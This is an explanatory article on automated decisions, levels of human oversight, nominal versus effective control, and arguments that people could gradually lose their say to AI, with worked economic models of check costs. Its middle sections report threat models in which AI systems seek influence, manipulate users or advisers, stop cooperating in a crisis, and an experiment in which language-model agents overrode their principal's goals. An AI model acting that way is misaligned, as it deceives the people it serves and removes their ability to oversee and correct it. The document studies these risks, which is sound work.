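# Automated decisions and the prospect of no human in the loop

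## What it means to take a person out of a decision

Automated decision-making is the use of computer systems to make decisions that people would otherwise make, such as whether a card payment goes through, who gets a loan, or which patient a doctor sees first. Some of these systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others rely on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Organisations adopt both kinds because, for a growing number of decisions, software is cheaper, faster or more consistent than staff.

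Some people who study the long-run effects of AI conclude that if every organisation replaces people wherever a machine does the job for less, few important decisions will eventually have a person in them, without anyone choosing that result or any AI system seizing control. Whether they are right depends partly on what it means for a decision to "have a person in it", a phrase people use for very different arrangements.

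The example throughout is a woman who delivers parcels for a living and asks her bank for a £20,000 loan to buy a van. In the first version, a loan officer handles everything, and in the last, no employee of the bank sees her application.

### The parts of a decision

The officer may need only ten minutes, but he does several different things in that time. He gathers information, such as her bank statements and the price of the van. He predicts how likely she is to repay. He weighs the possible outcomes, including the loss if the loan goes bad and the business the bank gives up if it turns away a good customer. He chooses, then acts by releasing the money or sending a refusal. If the loan fails, he answers for it to his manager.

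*The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, divides human activities in nearly the same way, into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcomes. In its example of a visit to the doctor, the X-rays and blood tests are data, and the forecast of what each treatment would do is prediction. The doctor uses judgment to weigh those forecasts against the patient's age, lifestyle and family.

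*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) formally distinguishes prediction from judgment. A decision-maker chooses an action *x*, whose payoff *u(x, θ)* also depends on a state of the world *θ* that is not yet known. A prediction is a signal *s* that sharpens the decision-maker's beliefs about *θ*, from *F(θ)* to *F(θ|s)*. The best action maximizes the expected payoff, ∫ *u(x, θ)* d*F(θ|s)*. Standard decision theory takes the payoffs as known, but in this paper someone has to work out what each outcome is worth, which takes time and effort. Agrawal and colleagues call this work judgment.

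An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose the bank earns £2,000 if the woman repays and loses £10,000 if she defaults. If *p* is the probability that she repays, lending beats refusing when 2,000*p* is greater than 10,000(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above roughly 83 per cent. The bank's model estimates her probability at 80 per cent, so the bank refuses her. If a manager then decides that refusing a customer who would have repaid costs the bank £1,000 in later business, the threshold drops to about 77 per cent and she gets her van, even though the model's prediction hasn't changed.

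A bank can therefore automate a decision completely and still depend on human judgment. Someone at head office works out once what a default and a lost customer cost, then writes the threshold into a program that applies it to every applicant. A different person now does the weighing, and does it earlier. Agrawal and colleagues also assumed that only people can do this weighing. That was a fair reading of machine learning when they presented the work in 2017, but it is less accurate now. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a loan-servicing agent, a program built on a language model, that reads an account's history and proposes whether to restructure the debt or freeze the account. The agent may weigh the options badly, but nobody has to set out the answer for each kind of case in advance. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb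 (2018) themselves point out a way around their assumption in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. Every time a person overrides the machine, they note, the override becomes a training example, and with enough of these examples prediction can replace judgment.

### In, on, over and out of the loop

People usually describe a person's place in an automated decision in terms of a "loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term to aviation, the debate on autonomous weapons and machine learning. In machine learning, a "human in the loop" may be somebody who labels old loan files so that a model can learn from them. That person has no say over the van, so the terms need fixed meanings.

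The bank first buys software that scores each application and recommends an answer. No money moves until the officer clicks "approve". He is **in the loop**, meaning that a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares this position to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the person's contribution.

A year later the bank reverses the default. The system now sends out its approvals and refusals by itself after an hour's delay, while the officer watches the queue and can stop any of them. He is **on the loop**, meaning that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux call this a switch and argue that the person's role has changed in kind. An older engineering scale of automation puts the two arrangements on neighbouring levels, 5 and 6, as though they differed only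 slightly in degree. The officer's lunch break supports Baum and Laux's argument, because applicants had to wait for him to come back when he was in the loop, but now the decisions go out while he is away.

Applications multiply and the bank stops watching the queue. A credit committee sets the threshold, fixes the default rate that the bank will tolerate, and reads figures for the whole portfolio every quarter. Its members are **over the loop**: people set the goals and review overall results, but not single decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues note that this arrangement copes with large numbers and notices harm to individuals late. If the woman gets a mistaken refusal in January, the committee may correct the threshold in April, which helps the next applicant and does nothing for her. (Baum and Laux class such arrangements as remote forms of being on the loop, but they agree that neither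 limits set beforehand nor reviews held afterwards can step into the single decision.)

Finally, the system adjusts its own threshold as repayments come in. Nobody reads the quarterly report, though somebody may still receive it, and software answers the complaints. People are now **out of the loop**, meaning that no person approves, watches or reviews the decisions in a way that could change them.

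A bank need not pass through these stages in order, and it can run several at once, with a committee over the loop for small loans and an officer in the loop for large ones. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all the practitioners described a human in the loop as today's default, but many expected a shift to people on the loop. One, from the energy industry, spoke of building up confidence until "we can incrementally release the human". These expectations come from one set of interviews, and they are weak evidence of how fast anyone will act on them.

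### Nominal oversight

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems altogether. In their view, it lets a seller reassure buyers that a human is "in the loop" without saying what that human can see, when they can intervene, or whether intervening has any effect. The four terms are still useful for describing a person's position relative to a decision, but they don't specify whether the person can influence it.

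Oversight is nominal when a person is formally responsible for a decision but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change it. Control is effective if the person could have changed the outcome with the time and information they had. In the loan-servicing example of Darapaneni and colleagues, a reviewer looks at about 300 proposals a day. Over an eight-hour day without a break, that leaves 96 seconds for each, which is enough time to read a summary but not to call the borrower or find out why the software rated her as it did.

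*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out four conditions that an overseer must meet. The first is causal power, which for the loan officer means an override button that works. The second is epistemic access, meaning he knows enough about the applicant, the software and the consequences of stepping in. The third is self-control, which includes staying attentive late in the day. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning he wants to catch mistakes, which is doubtful if the bank pays him by the file. How much power and knowledge he needs depends on the setting.

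An officer who approves everything is therefore still in the loop, because no money is paid until he clicks, but he oversees nothing. Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared colleague on the loop may protect applicants better. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. This illusion also makes it unclear who answers for the result, which is the last part of the decision. *Don't blame me* (2026) explains that holding someone responsible normally requires that their actions caused the outcome and that they understood the situation. In its experiment, which involved a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one.

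This question is hard to answer from a bank's records. An officer who agrees with the software 99 times in 100 may have stopped reading the files, or may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The software may also be right 99 times in 100. The agreement rate is the same in each case. A bank could learn more by adding files with known errors to the officer's queue and counting how many the officer catches.

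### Handing over the work and handing over the say

Automating a task means having a machine perform some part of the decision, whereas automating the authority means letting the machine's output take effect without anyone's agreement. Software can do almost all the work on a loan and still leave the decision to a loan officer. A one-line rule that refuses everyone with a missed payment in the past year does hardly any work and needs no AI, but once the bank lets it run unchecked, the officer no longer makes the decision.

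A person can lose authority over a decision without formally giving it up. In their 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues use a distinction from the economics of organisations between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which lies with whoever or whatever actually decides. Their model applies easily to the bank. The officer handles many kinds of application, and each kind may involve hidden facts that change the value of lending by an amount Δ. The more kinds he monitors, the worse he judges each one. His best plan is to set a cut-off, examine the kinds where Δ is above it, and accept the machine's prediction for the rest.

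At the cut-off, the loan officer's attention would still improve the decision. He withholds it because giving it would leave less for the cases where his judgment matters most. If those cases become more common, the cut-off rises and he leaves more kinds of application to the machine, though on paper he still decides every loan. The model assumes that the officer wants only to make good decisions, so laziness plays no part in the result.

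In the *SCHUFA* case, Baum and Laux report, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that when the lender adopts the score without further thought, producing it amounts to making the decision.

### Automatability

Automatability is how cheaply and reliably a machine can make a decision, compared with a person. It can rise because software improves or because the people who make the decision, such as loan officers, become expensive or overworked.

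Consumer lending meets most of the conditions for automating a decision. The result is measurable, since borrowers either repay or do not. Lenders start to get feedback on a van loan within months, though it can take them far longer to learn that a forecast about a twenty-five-year mortgage was wrong. Banks have plenty of data on past loans, but they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. A model costs little to run and returns a score almost at once. A bank can also install one good model in every branch, along with any flaw it has, instead of hiring and training more good loan officers.

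Other decisions lack these advantages. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of presidential elections, which happen too rarely to provide enough cases to learn from. Privacy concerns can prevent access to data. Staff may also spoil the training if they realise that the system they are teaching will replace them.

In their 2019 chapter, the economists speculate that machines will take both the most common cases and the strangest ones, leaving people the cases in between rather than all the hard ones. Common cases have a known best answer, which a programmer can write down. For the strangest cases, nobody knows anything better than a default such as "refuse", which a machine can also apply. People would keep the moderately unusual cases, such as a fruit picker who earns her year's income in ten weeks. Even these may not stay with people, since the bank can study each human ruling and perhaps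 program it.

Automatability does not include the work a person must do to check whether the machine's decision is right, so a decision can be easy to automate but still hard to check.

### Stakes

A high-stakes decision is one whose errors seriously harm the people it affects or are hard to reverse for them, such as a sentence, a diagnosis, a benefit refusal or a military strike. The bank's possible £10,000 loss does not count under this definition. The woman with the van loses little if another lender puts the mistake right within a week, but she loses her living if her delivery contract is cancelled in the meantime.

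How much an error hurts someone does not settle how well a machine compares with a person, so all four combinations occur:

- **Low stakes, easy to automate:** filtering spam. Users correct the filter constantly, and they can usually fetch a misplaced message back.
- **Low stakes, hard to automate:** seating guests at a wedding. The relevant facts are in the couple's heads, and typing out who has quarrelled with whom could take longer than drawing the plan.
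- **High stakes, hard to automate:** taking a child away from its parents. The court never sees how the child would have fared under the opposite ruling, and people disagree about what a good result would be.
- **High stakes, easy to automate:** emergency braking in a car. Baum and Laux point out that it happens too fast for a person to correct, although someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

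The two properties may conflict somewhat in practice, because many of the most serious decisions are rare and so leave little data. A decision's place on the list can also change. When banks kept repayment histories in paper ledgers, a machine had little to learn from. Lending became far easier to automate once banks moved those records into databases, but a wrongful refusal harmed the applicant as much as before.

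## The argument that no human will be left in the loop

The expectation that people will drop out of most important decisions rests on five premises. The main sources word them differently, and some leave one or two out.

1. AI systems become better, cheaper or faster than people at most decisions.
2. Each decision goes to whoever, or whatever, makes it best for the price.
3. Once the machine is good enough, a human check adds more cost and delay than value.
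4. Organisations that keep the check lose to those that drop it.
5. Human skills and institutions decay through lack of use, so the change is hard to reverse.

Therefore, people end up with little say over outcomes.

The bank from the van loan could go through all five steps without anyone intending the result. Its software predicts defaults better than its officers do, so head office lets it decide small loans and later large ones. For a while an officer still approves each decision, which takes two days and rarely changes anything. A rival that pays out within a minute starts to win customers, so the bank drops the officer's approval. Ten years later a new director wants people to judge loans again and finds that nobody at the bank knows how.

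Premise 3 does not follow from premise 1. Software that makes fewer mistakes than the officer may make different ones, some of which he would catch. The conclusion doesn't follow from the five premises alone, because they concern who makes each decision, but a say over outcomes also depends on who sets the goals and who can replace the decision-maker.

### Evidence that bears on each premise

Experiments that give people and machines the same cases test premise 1. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of decision systems, in which AI outperformed people on some tasks but not on others. This mixed record does not refute a premise about the future, but the premise does depend on AI continuing to improve. In scenarios of gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small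 steps. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for taking uninterrupted technological progress for granted. A war that cut off the supply of computer chips, for example, could leave people in charge of every decision that machines had not yet mastered, though it would not by itself return the decisions that people had already handed over.

Premise 2 is a claim about what organisations do, so the best evidence for it is a record of the decisions they have given to machines. Those choices can depend on law as well as price. The interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* include a case from defence surveillance in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. Until that law changes, the organisation can't move its people from in the loop to on the loop, however good the technology becomes.

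Testing premise 3 means comparing a machine alone with the same machine plus a human reviewer. According to Wilson and colleagues, Vaccaro's survey found that combining people with AI lowered performance where the AI was better than the people and raised it where the AI was not. If that pattern holds, human checks lose their value as machines improve, which supports the argument. Human checks also lose value when there are too many cases to review. Darapaneni and colleagues rate approval of each decision as the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and they warn that it turns into rubber-stamping when cases come too fast. They would keep people in the loop only for decisions above a certain value or for vulnerable groups. A bank that followed this advice would drop most of its human checks and keep those for which premise 3 is least convincing.

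Supporting premise 4 requires cases in which an organisation kept people in its decisions and lost business, money or a war to one that did not. Clear cases may take a while to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. The bank would then first lose customers to a rival whose officers have better software, and people would still make decisions at both banks. The rival's success would show that a person with AI outperforms a person without it, but not whether AI alone outperforms both.

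Studies of skill loss and attempts to take decisions back from machines both bear on premise 5. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, imagines a state around 2049, after the arrival of AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Each time officials let the machines bypass them, their institutions get worse at exercising judgment. Eventually people still have their votes and formal authority, but automated processes determine the results. This hypothesis about a mechanism may be hard to test in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over armed forces could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded their authority. It suggests tracking the decline over years, once researchers have formally defined what to look for.

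### Christiano's two versions

An early version of the argument appears in *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (Christiano 2014), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI would speed up growth, push down wages, and end the period in which human values alone steer the future. On the last point, he observed that very little besides human preferences pushes society towards particular goals. Companies are a weak exception. PepsiCo pursues profit, but it is made up of people legally bound to act for other people, and it would be surprising if it controlled 30 per cent of the world's resources for a purpose no human cared about. Automation could weaken that restraint, because machines would manage, invest, and design the next machines.

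Christiano considered the reply that people might keep making the important decisions at such a company with the help of ever more elaborate assistants. He thought this became implausible as the economy grew. He asked readers to imagine 7 billion humans trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then 70 trillion. Each person, including children and pensioners, would have to manage 1,000 workers, and then 10,000. In the 2014 essay, the AI systems that people leave alone "outnumber and outperform" those that people manage closely, which amounts to premises 3 and 4 combined.

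He hedged this prediction more than the other two, calling it speculative. He thought coordination was most likely to prevent this one, because people would give up much less by regulating against it than by holding back growth or keeping humans in work.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains how people could lose their say while the usual indicators improve. A police force can learn by trial and error how to reduce reported crime, but not how to reduce crime itself, because some methods that cut reports, such as discouraging complaints, don't reduce crime. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so institutions get much better at hitting measurable targets without getting correspondingly better at serving the purposes behind them. For a while people notice the gap and improve the measures, but eventually that work also becomes too complex for human reasoning,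 and they automate it with another measurable target.

Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone would agree that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. Some states might slow down, but he thought they would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily, which is premise 4 applied to countries.

The second half of the essay describes a different danger. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would have a reason to score well in training. They could be useful for years and then stop cooperating during a war or a natural disaster. Military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing happens. The five premises do not depend on this argument, so a reader who doubts that AI systems will seek influence can still accept the first half.

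### AI Impacts and *Gradual Disempowerment*

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote the shortest version of the argument for the wiki of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) begins with cars, where human control may soon become a disadvantage and therefore rare, and extends the pattern to all uses of human judgment. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.) The argument has five premises: (1) AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions; (2) most decisions will therefore go to them wherever competence matters; (3) they will also take over some decisions that nobody gave them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations; (4) if AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future;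 and (5) a future that people don't control will be bad by human standards.

The entry says the argument could rest on cheapness or speed instead of competence. The argument has no premise about human checks, competition between organisations or the difficulty of turning back. The entry quotes a 2014 remark by Christiano in support, but lists him only among people who "probably" endorse the argument.

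Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from institutions instead of decisions, and their argument has six claims:

- Economies, states and other large systems broadly give people what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
- People keep these systems in line through deliberate acts such as voting, and also implicitly, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
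- As the systems come to depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
- Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
- Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company turns its wealth into influence over the law.
- If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may even be unable to keep themselves alive.

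Premise 4 is not among the six claims, but the paper relies on it to explain why firms would adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that companies insisting on strict human oversight would be at a serious disadvantage against companies willing to cede control. The paper also strengthens premise 5 with what it calls anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects software to judge loans in ten years has little reason to train as a loan officer now, and the bank has little reason to train her. Skills can therefore start to disappear before the software is ready to replace them, and the shortage of skilled people then gives firms another reason to adopt it.

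The versions also reach different conclusions. In Christiano's 2014 essay, human values become one influence among several. AI Impacts adds that this outcome is bad, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could be permanent and might end in extinction. The five premises lead only to the conclusion that people have little say, which someone could accept and welcome. Matthew Adelstein, who writes on ethics, comes close to this in a conversation published by Forethought, where he was a visiting scholar. He considers handing high-stakes decisions to AI the most likely route to a great future, because he thinks locking in current human values would be a catastrophe.

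### Decisions that nobody handed over

The most contentious part of AI Impacts' version of the argument is its premise that AI systems take decisions for themselves. The wiki entry illustrates this premise with a passage by the researcher Richard Ngo in which AI assistants manipulate their users and gain responsibilities until they effectively run large companies. The scenario assumes that AI systems will pursue power and deceive people to get it.

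The argument does not depend on that belief. The next step in AI Impacts' argument requires only that AI systems make *most* decisions, which could happen if people hand those decisions over. Kulveit and colleagues say their scenario does not require AI systems to coordinate to seek power.

Dropping the premise leaves unexplained how people would lose the decisions they meant to keep. Suppose the bank's credit committee reserves the right to set the default rate that the bank will tolerate, and asks the software for a recommendation each year. In the first year, the members argue about it for an afternoon. By the sixth year, every recommendation has turned out well and the members adopt them unread, though the software has never deceived anyone. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes that a purely advisory system gains control as fast as its user stops questioning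 its advice. How fast that happens depends on the system's own outputs, so a test before launch that finds no single answer capable of much harm misses the problem.

### People already use software that is better than they are

The step from "AI systems make most decisions" to "people lose control" is harder to defend. AI Impacts itself lists the main counterexample. People own software that is far superior to them and makes many "decisions" to carry out their wishes, yet they do not generally seem to lose power as a result.

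Suppose the woman finally gets her van. Her navigation app picks perhaps 300 turns a day, and it tracks traffic better than any driver could. She makes a handful of decisions, such as which delivery contract to take and when to go home. The app makes nearly all the decisions about where the van goes, yet nobody would say it has taken control of her business.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a definition that fits her case. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It has four requirements:

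- The person must be able to set goals and change them later.
- The system she uses must sense what is happening, decide and act in a continuing loop.
- It must have enough capacity to cope with disturbances, such as a closed road.
- The goals of its parts must fit her own.

People can also lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. The driver has given up control of the route, but she has more control over her working day than she had with a paper map, because the parcels now arrive when she promised.

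Counting decisions is therefore a poor way to measure who has power. An AI system could make 99 per cent of a society's decisions and leave people in control, if they kept the few that the others depend on. If the system made those few, people could have very little control even if it made far fewer decisions overall.

### Hanson's reply to Christiano

The economist Robin Hanson used the theory of delegation to attack the same step. In economics, a principal is someone who pays another person, the agent, to act for them. The two rarely want exactly the same thing, and the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent may therefore earn more than the job would otherwise pay (an agency rent), and the principal may get less of what they wanted (agency failure). In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson read *What failure looks like* as a claim that these losses would grow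 so much as AI became more capable that people would end up worse off than before.

He thought it more plausible that the losses grow roughly in line with the gains. If *V* is the value that an agent's work produces and *λ* is the share that the principal loses by delegating, the principal keeps (1 − *λ*)*V*. If a human agent produces £100 of value and *λ* is a tenth, the principal keeps £90. If an AI agent produces £1,000 and *λ* is still a tenth, the principal keeps £900. The principal would keep less than the original £90 only if *λ* rose above 91 per cent.

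Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency problems showing that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Researchers have found that many other things make delegation harder, including hidden information, noisy results and agents who can easily coordinate. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the losses they predict tend to be modest. Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom, and doubted that the child would do worse, on average, if the candidates were more capable. He granted that something about AI might make it a special case, but put the burden of argument on those who say so.

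AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who uses almost the same analogy to reach the opposite conclusion. In her version, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no adult ally to help him choose. He can't tell from interviews, work trials and references which applicants will look after his interests and which are merely good at seeming to. The two stories differ mainly in what the child can find out about the candidates. Hanson's monarch gains from better candidates if honest ones are common or if dishonest ones get caught, but Cotra's heir can't catch the dishonest ones, and more capable applicants are better at passing his interview.

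Hanson lists hidden information among the things that make delegation harder, so his theory would predict larger losses if AI systems became harder to monitor as they improved. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same theory to agents built on language models, and identifies hidden information and conflicting goals as the sources of the gap between what people intend and what they get. There is little direct evidence on whether more capable agents are worse. A comment under Hanson's post summarises an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Both models are now old, and one shopping task can't establish whether losses grow faster than gains.

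Even if Hanson is right about the losses, the conclusion could still hold, because people can get richer and still have less say. In the example above, the principal is ten times better off and £100 goes to the agent or to waste. If AI-run businesses could keep their share and reinvest it, they might in time control much of the economy, even if no principal ever made a bad bargain. Hanson acknowledges that AI systems could grow rich this way and treats it as a separate, well-known concern. This could happen only if the law let such businesses keep some of their earnings instead of passing them all to human owners.

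### When delegates escape their principals

The driver with the navigation app can judge the result, because she knows by evening whether the parcels arrived. Shareholders and voters often find it harder to judge. The bank's credit committee might see defaults fall from 4 per cent to 3 per cent after a change to the software. The software may have become better at recognising who will repay, or it may have started to refuse nearly everyone who is self-employed, including some who would have repaid. The committee can't tell which from the default rate alone, and if the same software also writes the report explaining the fall, the committee has no independent way to find out. *What failure looks like* describes investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. In a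 2021 interview with Filan, the host of the AI podcast AXRP, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who gives instructions but finds that somehow nothing happens, and never learns whom to hold accountable.

Owners and voters can therefore direct their delegates only as far as they can judge results. They don't need to understand each decision, just as the driver doesn't need to understand how the app plans a route, but they need a source of information that their delegates don't control.

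Ordinary software also leaves people to choose the goals. A navigation app doesn't tell a delivery driver which contract to take. One practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expected this division to last, with AI doing much of the routine checking and people still deciding what a product should be. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to break down. They point out that a calculator does arithmetic but a person has to work out when arithmetic will help, whereas AI increasingly does both. So even if navigation apps have never hurt anyone's independence, that is weak evidence about a program that runs the whole delivery business, choosing the contracts as well as the turns.

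People can also take advice about goals without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* distinguishes deferring to an AI system from being disempowered by it, and holds that deference does harm when it leads to distorted beliefs, to value judgments that are not really the person's own, or to actions that do not fit their values. A driver who lets the program choose her contracts, but overrules it when she wants a week at home, still has control over her work.

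The director can overrule the AI system only if she has an alternative to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who holds authority. Many reasonable acts of delegation can together weaken people's ability to make those changes. The paper calls surviving humans' disempowerment permanent only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. Christiano gave Filan two reasons they might be unable to restore it. There may be no comparably efficient alternative to the AI systems, and systems that do nearly all the work could stop people from taking that work back. The second reason assumes that AI systems would resist, but the first depends only on premises 4 and 5. If no one at her bank can judge a loan, the director could still hire from a bank that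 kept its loan officers, provided such a bank has survived the competition.

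## When it pays to drop the human check

Whether a bank keeps its loan officers depends partly on what their checks cost and what they prevent. According to premise 3, a human check adds more cost and delay than value once the machine is good enough. We can calculate how good it has to be, using a rule and numbers invented for illustration.

### A break-even rule

An American health insurer uses software to decide which treatments it will pay for, and a nurse can check each decision before it takes effect. Let *c* be the cost of her check, *p* the software's error rate alone, *r* the error rate with her check, and *L* the loss from one error. Without the nurse, the insurer expects to lose *pL* on each decision. With her, it pays *c* and expects to lose *rL*. The check therefore pays only if

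(*p* − *r*) × *L* > *c*,

which makes the break-even loss *c* / (*p* − *r*).

Suppose a check costs $20, the software alone gets 4 per cent of decisions wrong, and the nurse cuts that to 2 per cent. Her check is worth paying for only if an error costs more than $1,000. The next version of the software gets 0.5 per cent wrong, and she cuts that to 0.4 per cent. Now an error must cost more than $20,000 to justify the check. The software makes one-eighth as many errors, but the break-even cost of an error is twenty times as high because the nurse also corrects a smaller share of them, one in five instead of one in two.

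These figures apply if the insurer bears the whole loss. If it bears only a tenth, because most of the harm falls on patients, both thresholds rise tenfold, to $10,000 and $200,000.

Waiting for the nurse also adds a cost to every decision, including those the software got right. If each delay costs the insurer $30, her check has to prevent $50 of expected loss instead of $20. If the insurer again bears the whole loss, the thresholds become $2,500 and $50,000. The insurer could tell her to hurry, but *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review worse when approval requests come too often or leave them too little time. Shortening the delay may therefore raise *r*.

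A check can also be worth nothing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, points out that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. In that case *r* equals *p*, and the insurer gets nothing for its $20. If *r* is higher than *p*, no stake is large enough to justify the check.

That can happen without the nurse getting any worse at her job. Suppose she catches half of the software's errors but also overturns 0.5 per cent of its correct decisions. If the software is wrong 4 per cent of the time, she removes 2 percentage points of error and adds about half a point, so she helps. If it is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, she removes a quarter of a point and still adds about half. She starts to do harm once the software's error rate falls below roughly 1 per cent. Real values of *p* and *r* have to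 come from experiments. *READY or Not* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether AI agents are fit for use in companies, recommends that firms measure their reviewers' success rate or state openly that it is an assumption.

### Checking some decisions and not others

The insurer can have the nurse check only some of the claims. Suppose it handles 10,000 claims and the software gets 50 of them wrong. The software marks 500 claims as uncertain, including 30 of the 50 it got wrong. The nurse catches half of the errors she sees and overturns no correct decisions, and each error costs the insurer $5,000.

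Checking all 10,000 claims costs $200,000 and prevents $125,000 of losses, so dropping the nurse would save the insurer money. Checking only the 500 uncertain claims costs $10,000 and prevents $75,000 of losses. Premise 3 could then be true of 95 per cent of the insurer's decisions but not the rest.

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) formally models a similar choice for long tasks that an AI agent does in stages. A person chooses which stages to inspect to minimise the sum of the inspection costs and the loss from a result that isn't what they wanted. In practice, a firm may not know where the errors are. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) offers an algorithm for that situation that allocates a fixed budget of human checks while learning which tasks need them most.

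These methods work only if somebody keeps checking. If the insurer stops all checks and the software's error rate rises back from 0.5 to 4 per cent, the insurer may not find out until patients sue. A few random checks can therefore be worth paying for even when none of them covers its own cost, because they let the insurer estimate *p*.

The insurer also saves less than $20 a claim by dropping the nurse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the work of checking moves elsewhere when supervision shrinks. Someone has to decide beforehand what the system may do, keep records while it runs, repair its mistakes and deal with people who dispute the result. The paper recommends focusing human attention on steps that are uncertain, hard to reverse or likely to affect people other than whoever delegated the task. A firm that follows the break-even rule would also have people check uncertain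 steps, but it has no reason to consider harm to others unless it bears some of the cost.

### A model of cheap work and expensive checking

The rule uses costs at a single moment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models how they change. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people across most intellectual work.) The paper's central claim is that the cost of automating a task falls quickly, while the verification cost, which is the cost of having a person check whether a machine's decision is right, barely changes.

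They line up all tasks from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty. In the simpler version of the model, the cost of automating task *i* is

*c*ₐ(*i*) = *i* / *K*,

where *K* stands for computing power together with the knowledge that machines can draw on. If *K* doubles, every task becomes half as expensive to automate. The verification cost is

*c*ₕ(*i*) = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*.

Here *w* is the wage of the person checking, *S* is that person's stock of experience, and *t*(*i*) is the time it takes for the outcome to show whether the decision was right. This might be milliseconds for an error in computer code and years for an investment in a young company. The delay counts as a cost here because someone remains responsible for the decision until the result is in, even if reading the file took only an hour. Experience helps because a good judge can often foresee a mistake.

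An employer automates a task when the cost of automating it, *c*ₐ, is below the wage. A human check is affordable when its cost, *c*ₕ, is below *B*, the most anyone will pay for it. In the break-even rule's notation, *B* equals the amount the check saves the payer, which is (*p* − *r*) × *L* times the payer's share of the loss.

The **measurability gap** is the share of tasks that machines can do for less than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. If machines can do 40 of them for less than people, and people can afford to check 60, the gap is −20 percentage points. If *K* doubles, machines can do 80 for less, but people can still afford to check only 60, so the gap becomes +20 points.

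The gap can be misleading because the 60 tasks that people can afford to check may not include all 40 that machines do. If only 30 tasks are in both groups, machines do 10 that nobody can afford to check, even though the gap is negative. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this. They say the danger comes from tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and they use the gap as a rough estimate of how many such tasks there are.

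Their two thresholds divide work into four zones. The names are theirs and the example decisions are invented.

| Zone | Is a machine cheaper? | Is a check affordable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Whether an invoice matches the delivery note |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | How much to lend on a twenty-five-year mortgage |
| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Where to cut into a wall to stop a leak |
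| Pure Tacit | No | No | Who should succeed the founder of a family firm |

A clerk can compare an invoice with a delivery note in seconds, and a plumber soon finds out whether the leak has stopped. A bank may wait decades to learn whether it judged a mortgage well, though software can price one at almost no cost. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks can be automated. Those that are easy to check move from the Artisan zone into the Safe zone, which is good news, but those that are hard to check move from the Tacit zone into the Runaway Risk zone.

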